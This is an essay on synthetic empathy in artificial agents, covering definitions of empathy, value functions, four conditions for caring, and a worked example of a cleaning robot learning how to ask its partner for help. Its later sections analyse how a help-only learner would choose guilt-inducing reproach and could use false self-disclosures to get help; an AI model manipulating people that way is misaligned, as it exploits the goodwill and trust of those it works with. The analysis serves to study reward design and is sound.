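# Synthetic empathy in artificial agents: whether an AI can come to care for a human partner, and how it would show it

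## Empathy, sympathy and care: the terms

Synthetic empathy is a proposed disposition in an artificial agent, such as a robot or a dialogue program. An agent with this disposition would change what it values and does in response to the state of the person it works with, whether or not it feels anything. The idea draws on psychology, moral philosophy and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. It is contentious partly because machines can already produce sympathetic sentences easily, and partly because psychologists have never agreed on what empathy is in people.

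Suppose a low, wheeled household robot cleans floors but cannot turn a door handle, lift a chair out of its way or tell whether the papers by the desk are rubbish. It depends on one person, its partner, for help with these things, and can get that help only by asking in words. One evening the partner comes home late, drops into a chair and says that work was awful. The robot replies, "That sounds like a hard day. When you have a minute, could you open the back-room door?" She gets up and opens it.

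Whether that was empathy depends on what led the robot to say it, and several different causes could have produced the same words. The robot might have read her mood correctly. Some internal state of its own might have worsened along with hers, or it might have been trying to make her evening better. Or it might have started with something kind only because that tends to make people cooperate.

The word "empathy" does little to distinguish these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". The German philosopher Theodor Lipps had used *Einfühlung* for both the experience of beauty and the way people recognise other minds. David Hume and Adam Smith had earlier written about much the same subject, which they called "sympathy". By 1935 the psychoanalyst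 Theodor Reik was complaining that the concept of empathy "has come to mean so much that it is beginning ...", as quoted in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*.

### Four things under one name

Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, describes a woman who starts to cry at lunch with a friend and explains that she is losing her job. The friend can see that she is hurt and scared, and feels sorry for her. The friend also feels uneasy, because there is talk of cuts at the friend's own workplace, and is briefly relieved to have escaped. Batson lists eight distinct states that someone in the friend's position might have and that researchers have called empathy. These states tend to occur together, so distinguishing them requires more unusual cases than this one.

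Perspective-taking is forming a correct model of what another person thinks, feels or needs; many papers call it cognitive empathy. A swindler can have it without wishing his victim well. *Pretending to Be Better Than They Are?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared 34 fraudsters in a Chinese prison with 31 other adults. One of the prisoners had posed as a government official who could get a house cheaply, and had kept the deposit. In such a scheme, the swindler has to judge, without being told, whether the victim believes him, and produce more proof if the victim doesn't. When both groups named the emotions in photographs of faces, the prisoners were much better at recognizing fear (by 1.3 standard deviations), somewhat better at surprise, and worse at happiness. They also rated themselves higher on perspective-taking.

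It is less clear from the data that the fraudsters lack goodwill. The two groups scored about the same on a questionnaire scale for concern, but it is difficult to know what to make of self-reported kindness from people convicted of face-to-face fraud. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both reading others and feeling, slightly larger in feeling, so the popular picture of the psychopath who reads others perfectly and merely fails to feel is unreliable too. The example of the swindler shows that reading people well is different from wishing them well, but it is less certain how often real people do the first without the second.

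Vicarious affect, which many papers call affective empathy, is a state in oneself that resembles another's feeling and is caused by it. The simplest example is one baby's crying setting off the other babies in a nursery. The newborns don't understand why the first baby is unhappy or intend to do anything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this reaction as emotional contagion, since infants cannot yet properly tell themselves from others.

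Researchers dispute whether babies who get upset at another baby's crying share its distress, since crying is an unpleasant noise and any unpleasant noise might upset them. In *Contagious Crying Revisited*, Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025) played one-minute recordings to 313 infants aged ten to eleven months in Uganda and Britain, while a thermal camera tracked the temperature of the nose, which shifts with emotional arousal. Each infant heard crying and one other sound, either laughter, babbling, or a siren edited to rise and fall in loudness as crying does. Crying changed nose temperature by about a quarter of a degree more than the siren did, and the infants frowned and whimpered slightly more, so the unpleasantness of the noise doesn't fully explain their response. But laughter changed the temperature about as much as crying did, so the temperature readings reflect arousal and cannot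 by themselves show that the infants shared anyone's distress.

Batson had raised a different doubt about the older studies of newborns. A baby who hears another baby cry may be competing for milk or comfort, much as all the chicks in a nest gape once one does. The newer comparison with a siren does not rule out this explanation, because a siren does not compete for milk. Whatever the reason for the crying, it does not soon develop into helping. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that toddlers under three, observed in their everyday surroundings, mostly responded to a classmate's crying with indifference.

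Concern, also called sympathy or compassion, is being moved by how well or badly someone is doing to try to improve it. For example, a nurse near the end of a long shift turns a patient she met that morning so that he will not get bedsores. She feels little, and certainly nothing like his pain. She may even misread him, taking his silence for pain when he is worrying about something else, and by next week she will have forgotten him. Still, she acts for his good. Scholars' definitions differ on how little a person can feel and still count as concerned. Batson treats concern as an emotion felt *for* the other person, so the nurse would have to feel at least a little sorry for him. The Stanford entry, citing the philosopher Max Scheler among others, allows that a detached recognition of someone's suffering might be enough.

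Care is lasting concern for a particular individual that guides action over time. For example, a woman might move back to her home town because her father is losing his sight. When she is absorbed in work, she isn't picturing his state of mind, feeling anything on his behalf or wanting to do anything for him. She still cares for him, and her care shows in where she lives and what she would do if he called. Another man with failing sight could not take her father's place, as one patient could take another's for a nurse who turns whoever is in the bed.

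### Why psychologists want narrower words

"Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," says the psychologist Mark Davis, who devised the questionnaire that Wang and colleagues gave to the fraudsters. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the 2026 Association for Psychological Science article that quotes him, describes a proposal by Davis and his coauthors to keep "empathy" only as the name for the whole area, an "empathy universe", and to use a more exact term from within it for every research claim. In their scheme, perspective taking means generating an internal model of another's thoughts or feelings. Vicarious affect occurs when seeing someone's emotion triggers a similar one in the observer, and sympathy or compassion is concern for another's well-being with a desire to relieve suffering. These terms all describe episodes, so care, which outlasts them, needs its own entry.

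Davis and his coauthors are trying to prevent two errors. The "jingle fallacy" is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the "jangle fallacy" is treating one thing as several because it has several names. Research on autism supplies examples of both. *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective* lists a study that used "emotional empathy" to mean concern and another that used it to mean sharing a feeling. A reader who compared their results as measures of "emotional empathy" would be comparing concern with shared feeling. Concern also appears in the list as "empathic care", "compassionate empathy" and "emotional concern".

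These confusions have practical consequences. *Seven Empathy Myths* (Martingano, Konrath and colleagues, 2025) examines popular beliefs, such as that empathy leads to burnout or that nobody can learn it, and typically traces them to a finding about one narrow kind of empathy that people have applied to every kind. Sharing patients' pain may well wear nurses out while acting for their good does not. Readers can't tell from a study of "empathy and burnout" that doesn't specify which of the two it measured.

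*A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 papers on empathy in language software and found that 28 defined it vaguely, left readers to infer a definition, or gave none. Most work in the field took empathy to be understanding someone's feelings and responding appropriately, which in practice meant detecting an emotion in a text and answering in a matching tone. Only eight of the papers judged their results on several items that covered both thought and feeling. The review concerns older systems, but it is still useful to know that researchers have often scored tone and called the score empathy. Lahnala and colleagues call for clear definitions, but theirs differ from Davis's. They place sympathy and compassion under "emotional empathy", while Davis's scheme separates concern from shared feeling.

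Such fine distinctions are open to objection, because several of these states can occur at once and researchers find it hard to measure one without the others. In the Stanford entry's example, a mourner at the funeral of a friend's child catches the sadness in the room, imagines how the parents feel, feels sorry for them, and worries about the work waiting at home. Batson replies that these are separate states, not components of a single thing, however often they coincide. He admits that he can find no historical or logical reason to prefer one set of labels, so the best a writer can do is choose a set and stick to it. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that ordinary people disagree about the word just as researchers do, and suggests that it would often be clearer to avoid "empathy" altogether.

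### Valuing as a means and for its own sake

Concern and care both involve valuing another's good, and people can value a thing in two ways. It has instrumental value to someone if she values it because it leads to something else she wants, and final value if she wants it for its own sake. Suppose Anna keeps an old car because it gets her to work. When her firm moves to the end of her street, she sells it without regret. Her neighbour values his car for its own sake, and still waxes it every Sunday though it has not started in six years. We can test for final value by taking away what the thing leads to and seeing whether the person still values it. The test is imperfect, since Anna might have kept the car for months out of habit. A thing can also have both kinds of value at once, as the neighbour's car presumably did while it still ran.

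Batson makes the same distinction between motives for helping. Someone upset by another's suffering, a state psychologists call personal distress, may help in order to stop being upset. The sufferer's relief then has only instrumental value to the helper. Someone who feels *for* the sufferer wants the relief for its own sake. The two can look identical from outside until there is an easy way to leave, because the distressed helper can then feel better by leaving. Batson cites a 1995 study in which parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at an infant's cry, while low-risk parents reported more sympathy and compassion. This is a correlation between self-reports, but it suggests that another's pain can deeply upset a person even when the other's good has no final value to them.

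### Reward, policy and value function

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some situation, called a state, takes an action and then receives a number, called the reward. The designer sets up the reward to be high when things go as the designer wants. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

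Rewards can be rare. The cleaning robot might get one point when the back room is clean and nothing for any step before that. To learn what a shut door means for its prospects it needs a forecast, and the value function is that forecast. For each state *s*, V(*s*) is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy: the expected sum of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. One common learning rule corrects the forecast after each step:

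V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

Here *s* is the state the agent has just left, *s′* is the state it has reached, *r* is the reward it got on the way, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the surprise, which equals what the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before.

The forecasts for the shut door and the open door both start at 0, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and the partner opens the door whenever the robot asks. On the first evening, opening the door brings no reward and leads to a state from which the robot expects none, so the forecast for the shut door stays at 0. Cleaning the room then earns the point, which raises the forecast for the open door to 0.5. On the second evening, the robot already expects reward once the door is open, so the forecast for the shut door rises to 0.225, and the one for the open door then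 reaches 0.75. On the third evening they reach 0.45 and 0.875, and in the long run they settle at 0.9 and 1. The robot was never rewarded for an open door. The open door has instrumental value because it lets the robot clean the floor behind it. A high number in a value function therefore means that the agent forecasts reward, not that it seeks the state for its own sake.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns by imitating text. Its developers run it over vast amounts of human writing and adjust it to assign a higher probability to the word that actually came next. At this stage, it does not learn from the effect a sentence had on its reader. The psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, accordingly calls a chatbot's comforting replies "a synthesis of human empathy".

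The robot could have learned to say "That sounds like a hard day" through rewards or by imitation. Over many evenings, it might have learned that its partner opens doors sooner after hearing those words. Or it might be reproducing what people tend to write when someone complains about work, in which case it would say the same to a partner who had never opened a door for it. Developers of commercial chatbots combine the two methods, training first by imitation and then with rewards, often for the answers that human raters preferred.

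## What synthetic empathy would consist in

The cleaning robot could have learned its kind remark from rewards or by imitation. Some researchers would say it has artificial or synthetic empathy either way, because neither term has a settled meaning.

In *Towards Artificial Empathy*, Asada (2014) used "artificial empathy" for empathy that a robot would have to develop. He argued that designers usually specify in advance how a robot should show empathy, so the behaviour does not carry over to new situations. He wanted robots to acquire empathy roughly as he thinks children do, starting with mimicry and emotional contagion. As a robot learned to tell itself from others, it would come to share and understand another's state, and later to respond with a different state of its own, such as sympathy. No model covered this whole process when Asada wrote, but one experiment he describes covers an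 early part of it. Watanabe and colleagues built a robot with a simple internal emotional state and a face to show it. A caregiver copied or exaggerated its expressions, as parents do with babies, and the robot learned to associate each expression on the caregiver's face with the state it was in at the time. Afterwards, the caregiver's expression alone could trigger the matching state.

People who study dialogue systems often mean something more modest by synthetic empathy. Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin (2023), in *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication*, contrast Asada's programme with current conversational systems, which have nothing like human empathy and aim only to reply in ways that people recognize as suitable to an emotion. In sociology, *Modeling understanding through synthetic empathy and the sociotechnical reconfiguration of care* (2026) sets aside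 whether AI can feel and treats synthetic empathy as "a sociotechnical model of understanding". In that sense, a customer-service program that apologizes on cue can be an example of synthetic empathy. *Teleological Empathy* (2026) calls the debate about real and fake empathy outdated.

The debate still matters to people who have to rely on such a program, because they can't tell from an apology on cue what the program will do when helping the customer means giving something up.

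### Four conditions

A stricter definition looks at what the agent does with the partner's state. On this definition, an agent has synthetic empathy if it meets four conditions:

1. It tracks the partner's state and keeps that state apart from its own.
2. The partner's state changes what the agent values, not only what it predicts.
3. Its acts and words follow from that valuing.
4. The valuing survives when the partner is no longer useful.

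Each condition excludes some agent that meets the other three.

Suppose the robot has an internal strain signal that rises when its motors overheat or when it hears a tearful voice, and it works to lower the signal. When its partner comes home crying, relief from strain becomes worth more to the robot than clean floors, so it retreats to its charging dock and switches off its microphone. Her crying has changed what it values and how it acts, and it would do the same if she could never open a door again. But it treats her distress as a malfunction of its own. Asada describes something similar in mice. A mouse that watches another receive electric shocks while a tone plays eventually freezes at the tone, though it has never been shocked itself.

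Some researchers would count the mouse as empathic. Stephan (2015), in *Empathy for Artificial Agents*, cites a broad definition that includes any process in which perceiving another creature produces a state that fits that creature's situation better than one's own. He prefers narrower notions for artificial agents, and the robot at its dock is a good reason to agree with him. An agent that cannot tell whose trouble it is has no reason to go to the person who has it. Tracking does not have to be perfect, though. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, point out that on many accounts, someone who tries to relieve a sadness that was never there still shows concern.

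An agent can also read its partner well without coming to value anything new. Suppose a robot is built to value a warm living room for its partner at six o'clock, whether or not she ever does anything for it. It notices that she is miserable, predicts that she will come home early, and turns on the heating sooner. It uses her misery only to decide when to heat the room. One way to check is to compare two situations that differ only in whether she is at ease or miserable. If the robot's value function gives both the same number, her state does not matter to it.

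A robot could have a value function that drops whenever its partner is miserable, while its wheels run on a timetable and a separate program answers her every complaint about work with "That sounds like a hard day." An engineer who inspected its memory would find that her misery registers as a loss but affects nothing the robot does. A shop assistant can be in much the same position if she is sorry for a customer but reads her sympathy off a card that she must read to everyone. Schaich Borg and Read note that definitions of empathy differ over whether it has to lead to action. For a partner, at least, a value function that never affects the robot's behaviour is no help, and the robot's kind words are no evidence that her misery registers. Requiring empathy to affect behaviour would not exclude a friend on another continent who can do nothing, provided that she would act if she could.

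The last condition excludes an agent that values its partner's ease only as a means to other rewards. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for a clean back room and can ask for help once an evening. She opens the door with probability 0.8 when she is at ease and 0.4 when she is miserable. If an open door is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, a shut door is worth 0.72 when she is at ease and 0.36 when she is miserable. Her ease is therefore worth 0.36 to the robot, which may well learn to cheer her up. If she then breaks both wrists and can no longer open the door in either mood, her ease is worth nothing to the robot once it has learned this. A second robot that also receives 0.2 directly whenever she is at ease would value her ease at 0.56 before the accident and 0.2 after it.

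Human affection can meet this condition even though it often begins in usefulness and often fades, because the condition requires only that the loss of usefulness should not by itself end the valuing. People seem to rely on something like this when they respond to sympathy. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that genuine human empathy leads us to expect closeness and future commitment. A partner who expected these from the first robot would be wrong just when she needed help herself.

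### The argument from feeling

None of the four conditions requires feeling, and many people would consider this a flaw. They would argue that empathy requires felt emotion and that machines feel nothing, so no machine has empathy.

In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) defends versions of both premises in arguing for a different conclusion, that people cannot empathize with ChatGPT. She leaves open whether chatbots can empathize with people. On the accounts she surveys, the emotion in empathy evaluates another's situation as good or bad and moves us to do something about it.

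The obvious objection to the first premise is that something unfelt might do both jobs. The robot that directly values its partner's ease registers her misery as a loss and acts to reduce it. Schaich Borg and Read report that researchers often describe emotional contagion as unconscious even in people. A defender of the premise can use a stricter definition, such as the one they quote from Smith, on which empathy requires conscious awareness of how another person feels and of what that feeling is like. The robot would then have at best a substitute for empathy. That definition is reasonable, but it does not show that the substitute would serve the partner any worse. Currie's point is more substantial. She suggests that an agent without emotions may be unable to make sense of emotional concepts. If she is right, an unfeeling agent would misread grieving people, for example, and so fail at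 tracking.

Concannon and colleagues treat empathy as something two speakers achieve together in conversation, which makes inner states less important. They discuss a call in which a child protection officer tells a caller, "you sound as though you're very upset". This wording shows that the officer is judging from what she hears, and it leaves the caller the authority on her own feelings. A program or a swindler could learn to talk like this, so the conversation alone cannot establish that either values the other person's good. Concannon and colleagues do not claim that it can, and they deny that current systems feel or are empathic.

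To support the second premise, Currie observes that ChatGPT 4o, now an old model, chooses words by the statistical relations between them, has no body, and does not prefer any state of affairs for itself. She also cites its statement that it does not act out of love. None of this tests whether the model feels anything. Its denials are weak evidence because training shapes what a program outputs about itself, and a description of a human brain that mentioned only firing cells would leave out feeling too. The best reply is that a chatbot's emotional language is also weak evidence, since a program trained to imitate human writing would produce it whether or not it felt anything.

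The argument can still rely on the weaker premise that a chatbot's words give no good reason to think it feels. But that premise supports only the weaker conclusion that the words give no good reason to credit the chatbot with felt empathy.

### The argument from vulnerability

Another argument holds that machines cannot care because care requires a vulnerable, mortal body, which they lack. O’Driscoll and Dechant write in *Processed Empathy* (2026), "An entity that cannot die cannot care". On their view, things matter to a living thing because it must keep maintaining itself, which biologists call autopoiesis, or die. We respond to others because we understand from our own case how fragile life is. An AI companion runs on hardware that has no stake in its own survival, so nothing matters to the companion, including the user.

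The first premise needs more support for its step from caring about oneself to caring about someone else. Swindlers are mortal too, so mortality is not enough to make someone care about others. It may not be necessary either. If a doctor could make the woman who moved home because her father is losing his sight immune to injury, illness and death, she would presumably still care whether he fell on the stairs, because her care seems to depend on his vulnerability rather than her own.

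O'Driscoll and Dechant could answer that she learned what harm is while she could still suffer it, and that a being with nothing to lose would never have learned it. This may be true, but it is a claim about how care arises, and all the evidence for it comes from living things, which are all vulnerable. That evidence leaves open whether an agent could come to care by some other route.

They also borrow Bekkers and Ciaunica's analogy that a computer can simulate a rainstorm perfectly without getting wet. Likewise, they argue, a program can process the information that someone is sad without feeling sad. But a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, so the analogy works only if caring is more like getting wet than like playing chess, which is the point in dispute. Feeling may well be like getting wet, but valuing someone's good and acting on it seems more like playing chess.

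One objection to the second premise is that robots have bodies that can break and batteries that run down. Asada describes WAMOEBA, a robot from Shigeki Sugano's group in Japan, whose emotional expressions depended on monitoring itself for self-preservation. A defender of the premise can reply that a flat battery is not bad for a robot in the way that starvation is bad for an animal, because the robot works again once someone recharges it, while a starving animal soon can't be saved. That is a fair description of existing robots, but engineers might be able to change it.

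### Giving machines something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) propose a way to design machines that feel. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, to stay alive. It does this through homeostasis, regulating its body to keep its condition within limits compatible with life. They argue that in creatures with minds, feelings express how that regulation is going and guide behaviour.

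Man and Damasio propose building machines that regulate themselves in a similar way, using soft materials and methods for combining signals from several senses. A cleaning robot with a soft skin that could tear, and sensors to detect the tears, would have its own reason to avoid broken glass, whereas a current robot would need a rule about glass. They expect such machines to have "equivalents to feeling" and to work better across a range of environments, but they claim only that the machines might acquire a source of motivation akin to feelings.

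A robot that protects its skin is looking after itself, and Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, extend the idea to caring for other people. They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on understanding and performing emotion, has overlooked affect, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. They propose making AI artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, adds that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves, whereas AI has no pain or death to fear.

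The comparison with sociopaths is only partly convincing. A swindler cheats people because he wants their money, and a program with no interests of its own lacks that motive. It can still do harm if its training rewards the wrong thing, but then the fault lies in the reward, and making the program vulnerable would not obviously correct it. Vulnerability could even make matters worse, because if the partner falls among broken glass, the robot with the delicate skin has a reason to stay away from her. The robot would also need to register her injury as a loss to itself, which researchers have tried in simulated agents.

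### What the job requires

Schaich Borg and Read doubt that every empathic machine should have the same set of abilities. They think designers should ask which abilities a given job requires, and they work through three medical examples.

The simplest case is a program that answers medical questions online. When doctors answer too abruptly on such forums, some people become too frightened or ashamed to seek more help, so the program has to answer so that they stay willing to listen and ask again. It needs to communicate some understanding of the person's situation, but a rough idea of whether the person feels good or bad may be enough. It can get this from statistical models, without consciousness, shared feelings or any motive of its own, though it may do better if it imitates someone who has these. Schaich Borg and Read cite a favourable response to ChatGPT's "I'm sorry to hear that you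 got bleach splashed in your eye", although they think ChatGPT had no way to feel sorry.

A care assistant for an elderly or disabled person needs much more information. If it is guiding a disoriented patient home, it helps to know whether he has noticed the traffic lights and can hear its instructions, so it may need cameras or other sensors as well as a model of what he believes and feels. It may also have to persuade him to take medicine he doesn't want. Schaich Borg and Read still think it can do all this without feelings. They are unsure whether it should pretend to have them, since "I really care about you" might comfort one patient but seem eerie or dishonest to another.

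Under the four conditions, the question-answerer needs only some tracking, and the assistant needs much better tracking. Schaich Borg and Read say that neither has to be motivated by the patient's good. Designers may find it hard to keep the assistant free of that motivation.

Suppose the patient wants to rest on a bench just when the assistant is due back at its charger. An assistant that gives his rest no weight will hurry him along. If its designers prevent this by adding his comfort to its objectives, his state will change what it values, which meets the second condition even if they didn't intend it to.

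The third example is a care provider, such as a therapist, whose patients need to feel that someone truly cares about them. Schaich Borg and Read accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine in this role would need real feelings. Those feelings would have to respond to the patient's welfare and reliably lead the machine to act on the patient's behalf, but they would not have to match what the patient felt. Schaich Borg and Read say that nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether it is possible.

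### Experience

A machine could meet the four conditions without being a care provider in this sense. Two robots could both track their partner's state, value her ease, act on that value and keep doing so after she broke her wrists, even if only one of them had experiences. Under the definition, both would have synthetic empathy.

Making the robots vulnerable would not settle the matter either. Damasio says in Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness* that a computer able to regulate itself and sense deviations would be "on the way to creating feelings". But a thermostat senses and corrects deviations, and few people think it feels cold. A machine that feels would have to differ from a thermostat in some further way, and theorists do not agree on what that is. A patient who wanted someone to feel for her would get that from only one of the two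 robots, and she could not tell which by checking the four conditions.

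## Learning which utterances make a partner willing to help

The four conditions describe an agent that has synthetic empathy, but not how an agent could come to meet them. A designer might write the partner's ease into the robot's reward. A more ambitious proposal is to make the robot depend on its partner for help and let it learn for itself that her state matters.

### From asking to predicting

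When the cleaning robot reaches the shut door of the back room, it has to ask its partner for help. It can ask in several ways and at first has no reason to prefer one, so it chooses more or less at random. After each request, the robot raises its forecast of how well that wording will work if the partner opens the door and lowers it if she stays in her chair, much as it learned the value of an open door.

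After a few weeks, the robot has a record of the same words succeeding on some evenings and failing on others. The failures might be chance, but they might also cluster on evenings when its partner came home late, dropped into her chair and answered in single words. If so, the robot can use those signs to predict her willingness to help, meaning the probability at that moment that she helps when asked, and choose its words accordingly. What it says tonight may also affect how willing she is tomorrow, so it has a reason to track what its words do to her. That reason doesn't settle whether it would come to value her for her own sake.

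The proposal is appealing because nobody has to tell the robot what tiredness is or which remarks are kind. It can work these out from what its partner does. But if she leaves a door shut, the robot can't tell from that alone whether she is unwilling to help or didn't realize it was asking for anything. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study of a street robot that got stuck and signalled for help, reports that nine passers-by walked on without knowing it needed any. Two of them mistook the waving of its flagpole for a greeting.

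A partner who doesn't help may also have understood that the robot needed help but not what to do. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), people wrote requests on behalf of a robot in a browser game, and two groups of listeners received the same requests. Listeners who saw labels for the robot's parts, the rooms or the controls succeeded 76.2% of the time, and those without the labels succeeded 47.9% of the time, although the writers knew that some listeners might lack information. All the listeners had agreed to play, so these results concern understanding rather than willingness. Still, a robot that counted every failure as reluctance might learn to apologize or flatter when the listener only needed to hear what the part looked like.

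### A worked example

Suppose the partner always understands the request. She is rested on half of all evenings and tired on the other half, and the robot can ask once an evening in one of three ways. It can make a plain request. It can acknowledge her effort first ("You've had a long day"), or it can reproach her ("You left me stuck out here all yesterday") so that she feels guilty. The probabilities that she helps are invented:

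| Utterance | Rested | Tired | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Acknowledgement | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Reproach | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The acknowledgement works slightly less well than the plain request when the partner is rested, perhaps because it is odd to be told you have had a long day when you haven't.

Setting reproach aside for now, a robot that only stores how often each phrase works will settle on the acknowledgement and get help 65% of the time. A robot that can tell whether the partner is rested or tired can follow a considerate policy, using the plain request when she is rested and the acknowledgement when she is tired. It then gets help ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.60 = 70% of the time.

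Reading her state is therefore worth 0.05 per request, or one extra open door every twenty evenings. That gain has to outweigh the cost of the sensors and computation, and any objection she has to a machine studying her face. If the robot judges her state correctly with probability *q*, on rested and tired evenings alike, and acts on its judgement, its success rate is 0.5 + 0.2*q*. It must be right more than three times in four to do better than a robot that says "You've had a long day" every evening without looking at her.

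On these numbers, many designers would sensibly stick with the stored phrase. A model of the hidden state is more useful when the robot can use it for several decisions. Suppose the robot makes a plain request without knowing whether she is tired, and she refuses. A robot that stores phrases lowers its rating of the plain request. A robot that models her state can infer from the refusal that she is probably tired. She would refuse a plain request on 70% of tired evenings and 20% of rested ones, so the probability that she is tired rises from one half to 7/9. The robot can use that estimate when it next speaks to her and when it decides whether to vacuum near her chair or to leave the back room for tomorrow.

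*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner of this second kind and is the closest existing work to the proposal. In an online game, 140 people played office workers who maintained computers in different rooms, often against a deadline. A mail robot that did not know the building sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The players did so properly on 29% of 1,260 requests. The researchers used these data to fit a formula for the probability that a person helps, based on how busy the person is, how often the robot has asked lately, and a hidden helpfulness that varies from person to person. Busy people helped less, and less still if the robot kept asking, but frequent asking made no clear difference to people with time to spare.

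Because the robot could not observe anyone's helpfulness directly, it began with a wide range of guesses about each person and narrowed them according to whether that person helped. It sometimes asked someone it knew little about, partly to find out how helpful they were. With new players, it did 1.5 times as well as versions that ignored either the person or the situation, asking less often and still receiving more help on average.

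A robot can learn to predict willingness to help from its record of being helped or refused, at least in a game. But the robot in the game chose only whether to ask, and always asked in the same polite words, so it could not have learned which words work. The game's deadlines determined how busy each player was, so the robot did not have to judge this from a face or a voice, which is harder.

### One request

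When reproach is again an option, a help-only learner, which is rewarded only for the help it receives, will choose it if it asks only once, because 0.80 is more than the 0.70 it could get by being considerate. Understanding its partner better would not change this, because reproach is the best choice whether she is rested or tired.

The robot might also learn that reproach works before it learns that kindness does. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 50 tries each of reproach and a plain request to establish that reproach gets more help, provided that it tried them on people it had never reproached before. The acknowledgement has a smaller advantage over the plain request, so establishing that advantage would take about 370 tries of each, or two years at one request an evening.

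The partner who gets up after a reproach is like Batson's distressed helper. She opens the door to stop feeling guilty, and the robot gets the same reward as if she had been glad to do it.

### Several requests

People remember reproaches, though. Suppose that after the first one, reproach gets help with probability 0.60 in every later round. Over three rounds, constant reproach gets help an expected 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 2.00 times, and the considerate policy 3 × 0.70 = 2.10 times. The two policies tie over two rounds, and the considerate policy gains 0.10 in each later round. If the relationship has no fixed end, the considerate policy does better whenever γ, the number that makes later reward count for less, is above 0.5. With γ at 0.9, as in the earlier example of the door, its expected discounted total is 7.0, compared with 6.2 for constant reproach.

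Here it matters more that the robot can tell whether its partner is rested or tired, because considerate behaviour then benefits the robot sooner. A robot that always uses the acknowledgement gets only 1.95 over three rounds, less than a robot that always reproaches, and does not overtake it until the fifth round.

Even in a lasting relationship, the robot may still learn to reproach her. The considerate policy beats constant reproach, but a single reproach followed by two considerate rounds beats both, with 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.70 = 2.20. This is because the example assumes that the first reproach makes only later reproaches less effective and doesn't change her response to kinder requests. Real resentment probably spreads further. If the first reproach also lowered the success of later considerate requests from 0.70 to below 0.65, opening with it would get the robot less help over three rounds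 than the considerate policy. Even then, a help-only learner would have no reason to hold back in the last round, when it has no later help to lose. A designer who wanted it to hold back there would have to give her welfare some weight of its own.

In a lasting relationship, the robot can learn that what it says can gradually reduce its partner's willingness to help. She benefits too, since she hears fewer reproaches. But this depends on the robot meeting the same person again and counting future help. A delivery robot that asks strangers on the street would see only the first-round success rate of 0.80, as would a manufacturer that pooled the first evening's data from ten thousand homes and installed the most successful phrase in every robot. A robot that counted only tonight's result would learn eventually, as its stored success rate for reproach fell towards 0.60, but by then it would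 have used up her goodwill.

### Does wording change what people do for machines?

The example assumes that a change of wording can shift the chance of help by tens of percentage points. Earlier studies have tested milder versions of this assumption. Nanavati and colleagues list several in which people were more likely to help robots that asked politely, gave a reason, indicated urgency or displayed emotion. *A Matter of Height* (2025), which is mainly about how a robot's height affects compliance, describes a 2012 experiment by Moshkina in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it seemed nervous and afraid. It also cites Saunderson and Nejat (2021), who found that people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority.

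An appeal to feeling can also lower trust in the robot. Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, put 24 people in a virtual street where a delivery robot was blocked, could not press the button at a crossing, or got stuck. It sought help by speaking, by displaying emotion, or by projecting a simple game onto the street, such as Pac-Man ghosts that a person could chase by pushing the robot free. The games made people most willing to help, especially when helping took physical effort. The spoken request struck people as less polite and caused more discomfort. The emotional display drew empathy but lowered cognitive trust, roughly people's reasoned confidence in the robot. The ranking is tentative because the study had only 24 participants and no real robot to push. Still, the loss of trust is a milder form of the effect of reproach in the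 worked example, where the robot gets help today but loses something it will need later.

An agent can also make people more willing to help by disclosing something about itself, even if the disclosure is fictional. Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy*, showed 918 people a three-minute video in which an animated character, presented as a colleague, chatted with them about work over lunch. They were then asked whether they would lend it money. Of those who had seen it talk about its own job, 79.7% said yes, compared with 72.9% when it talked about a hobby and 69.6% when it talked about the weather or the local area. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically significant, and the loan was hypothetical. The character's job was also fictional. If an agent rewarded only for getting help found such stories effective,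 it would have no reason to avoid false ones.

In all these studies, the researchers chose the words or displays in advance. They tested whether the way an agent asks affects a partner's willingness to help, which the proposal depends on, but not whether an agent could learn from the responses which ways of asking work.

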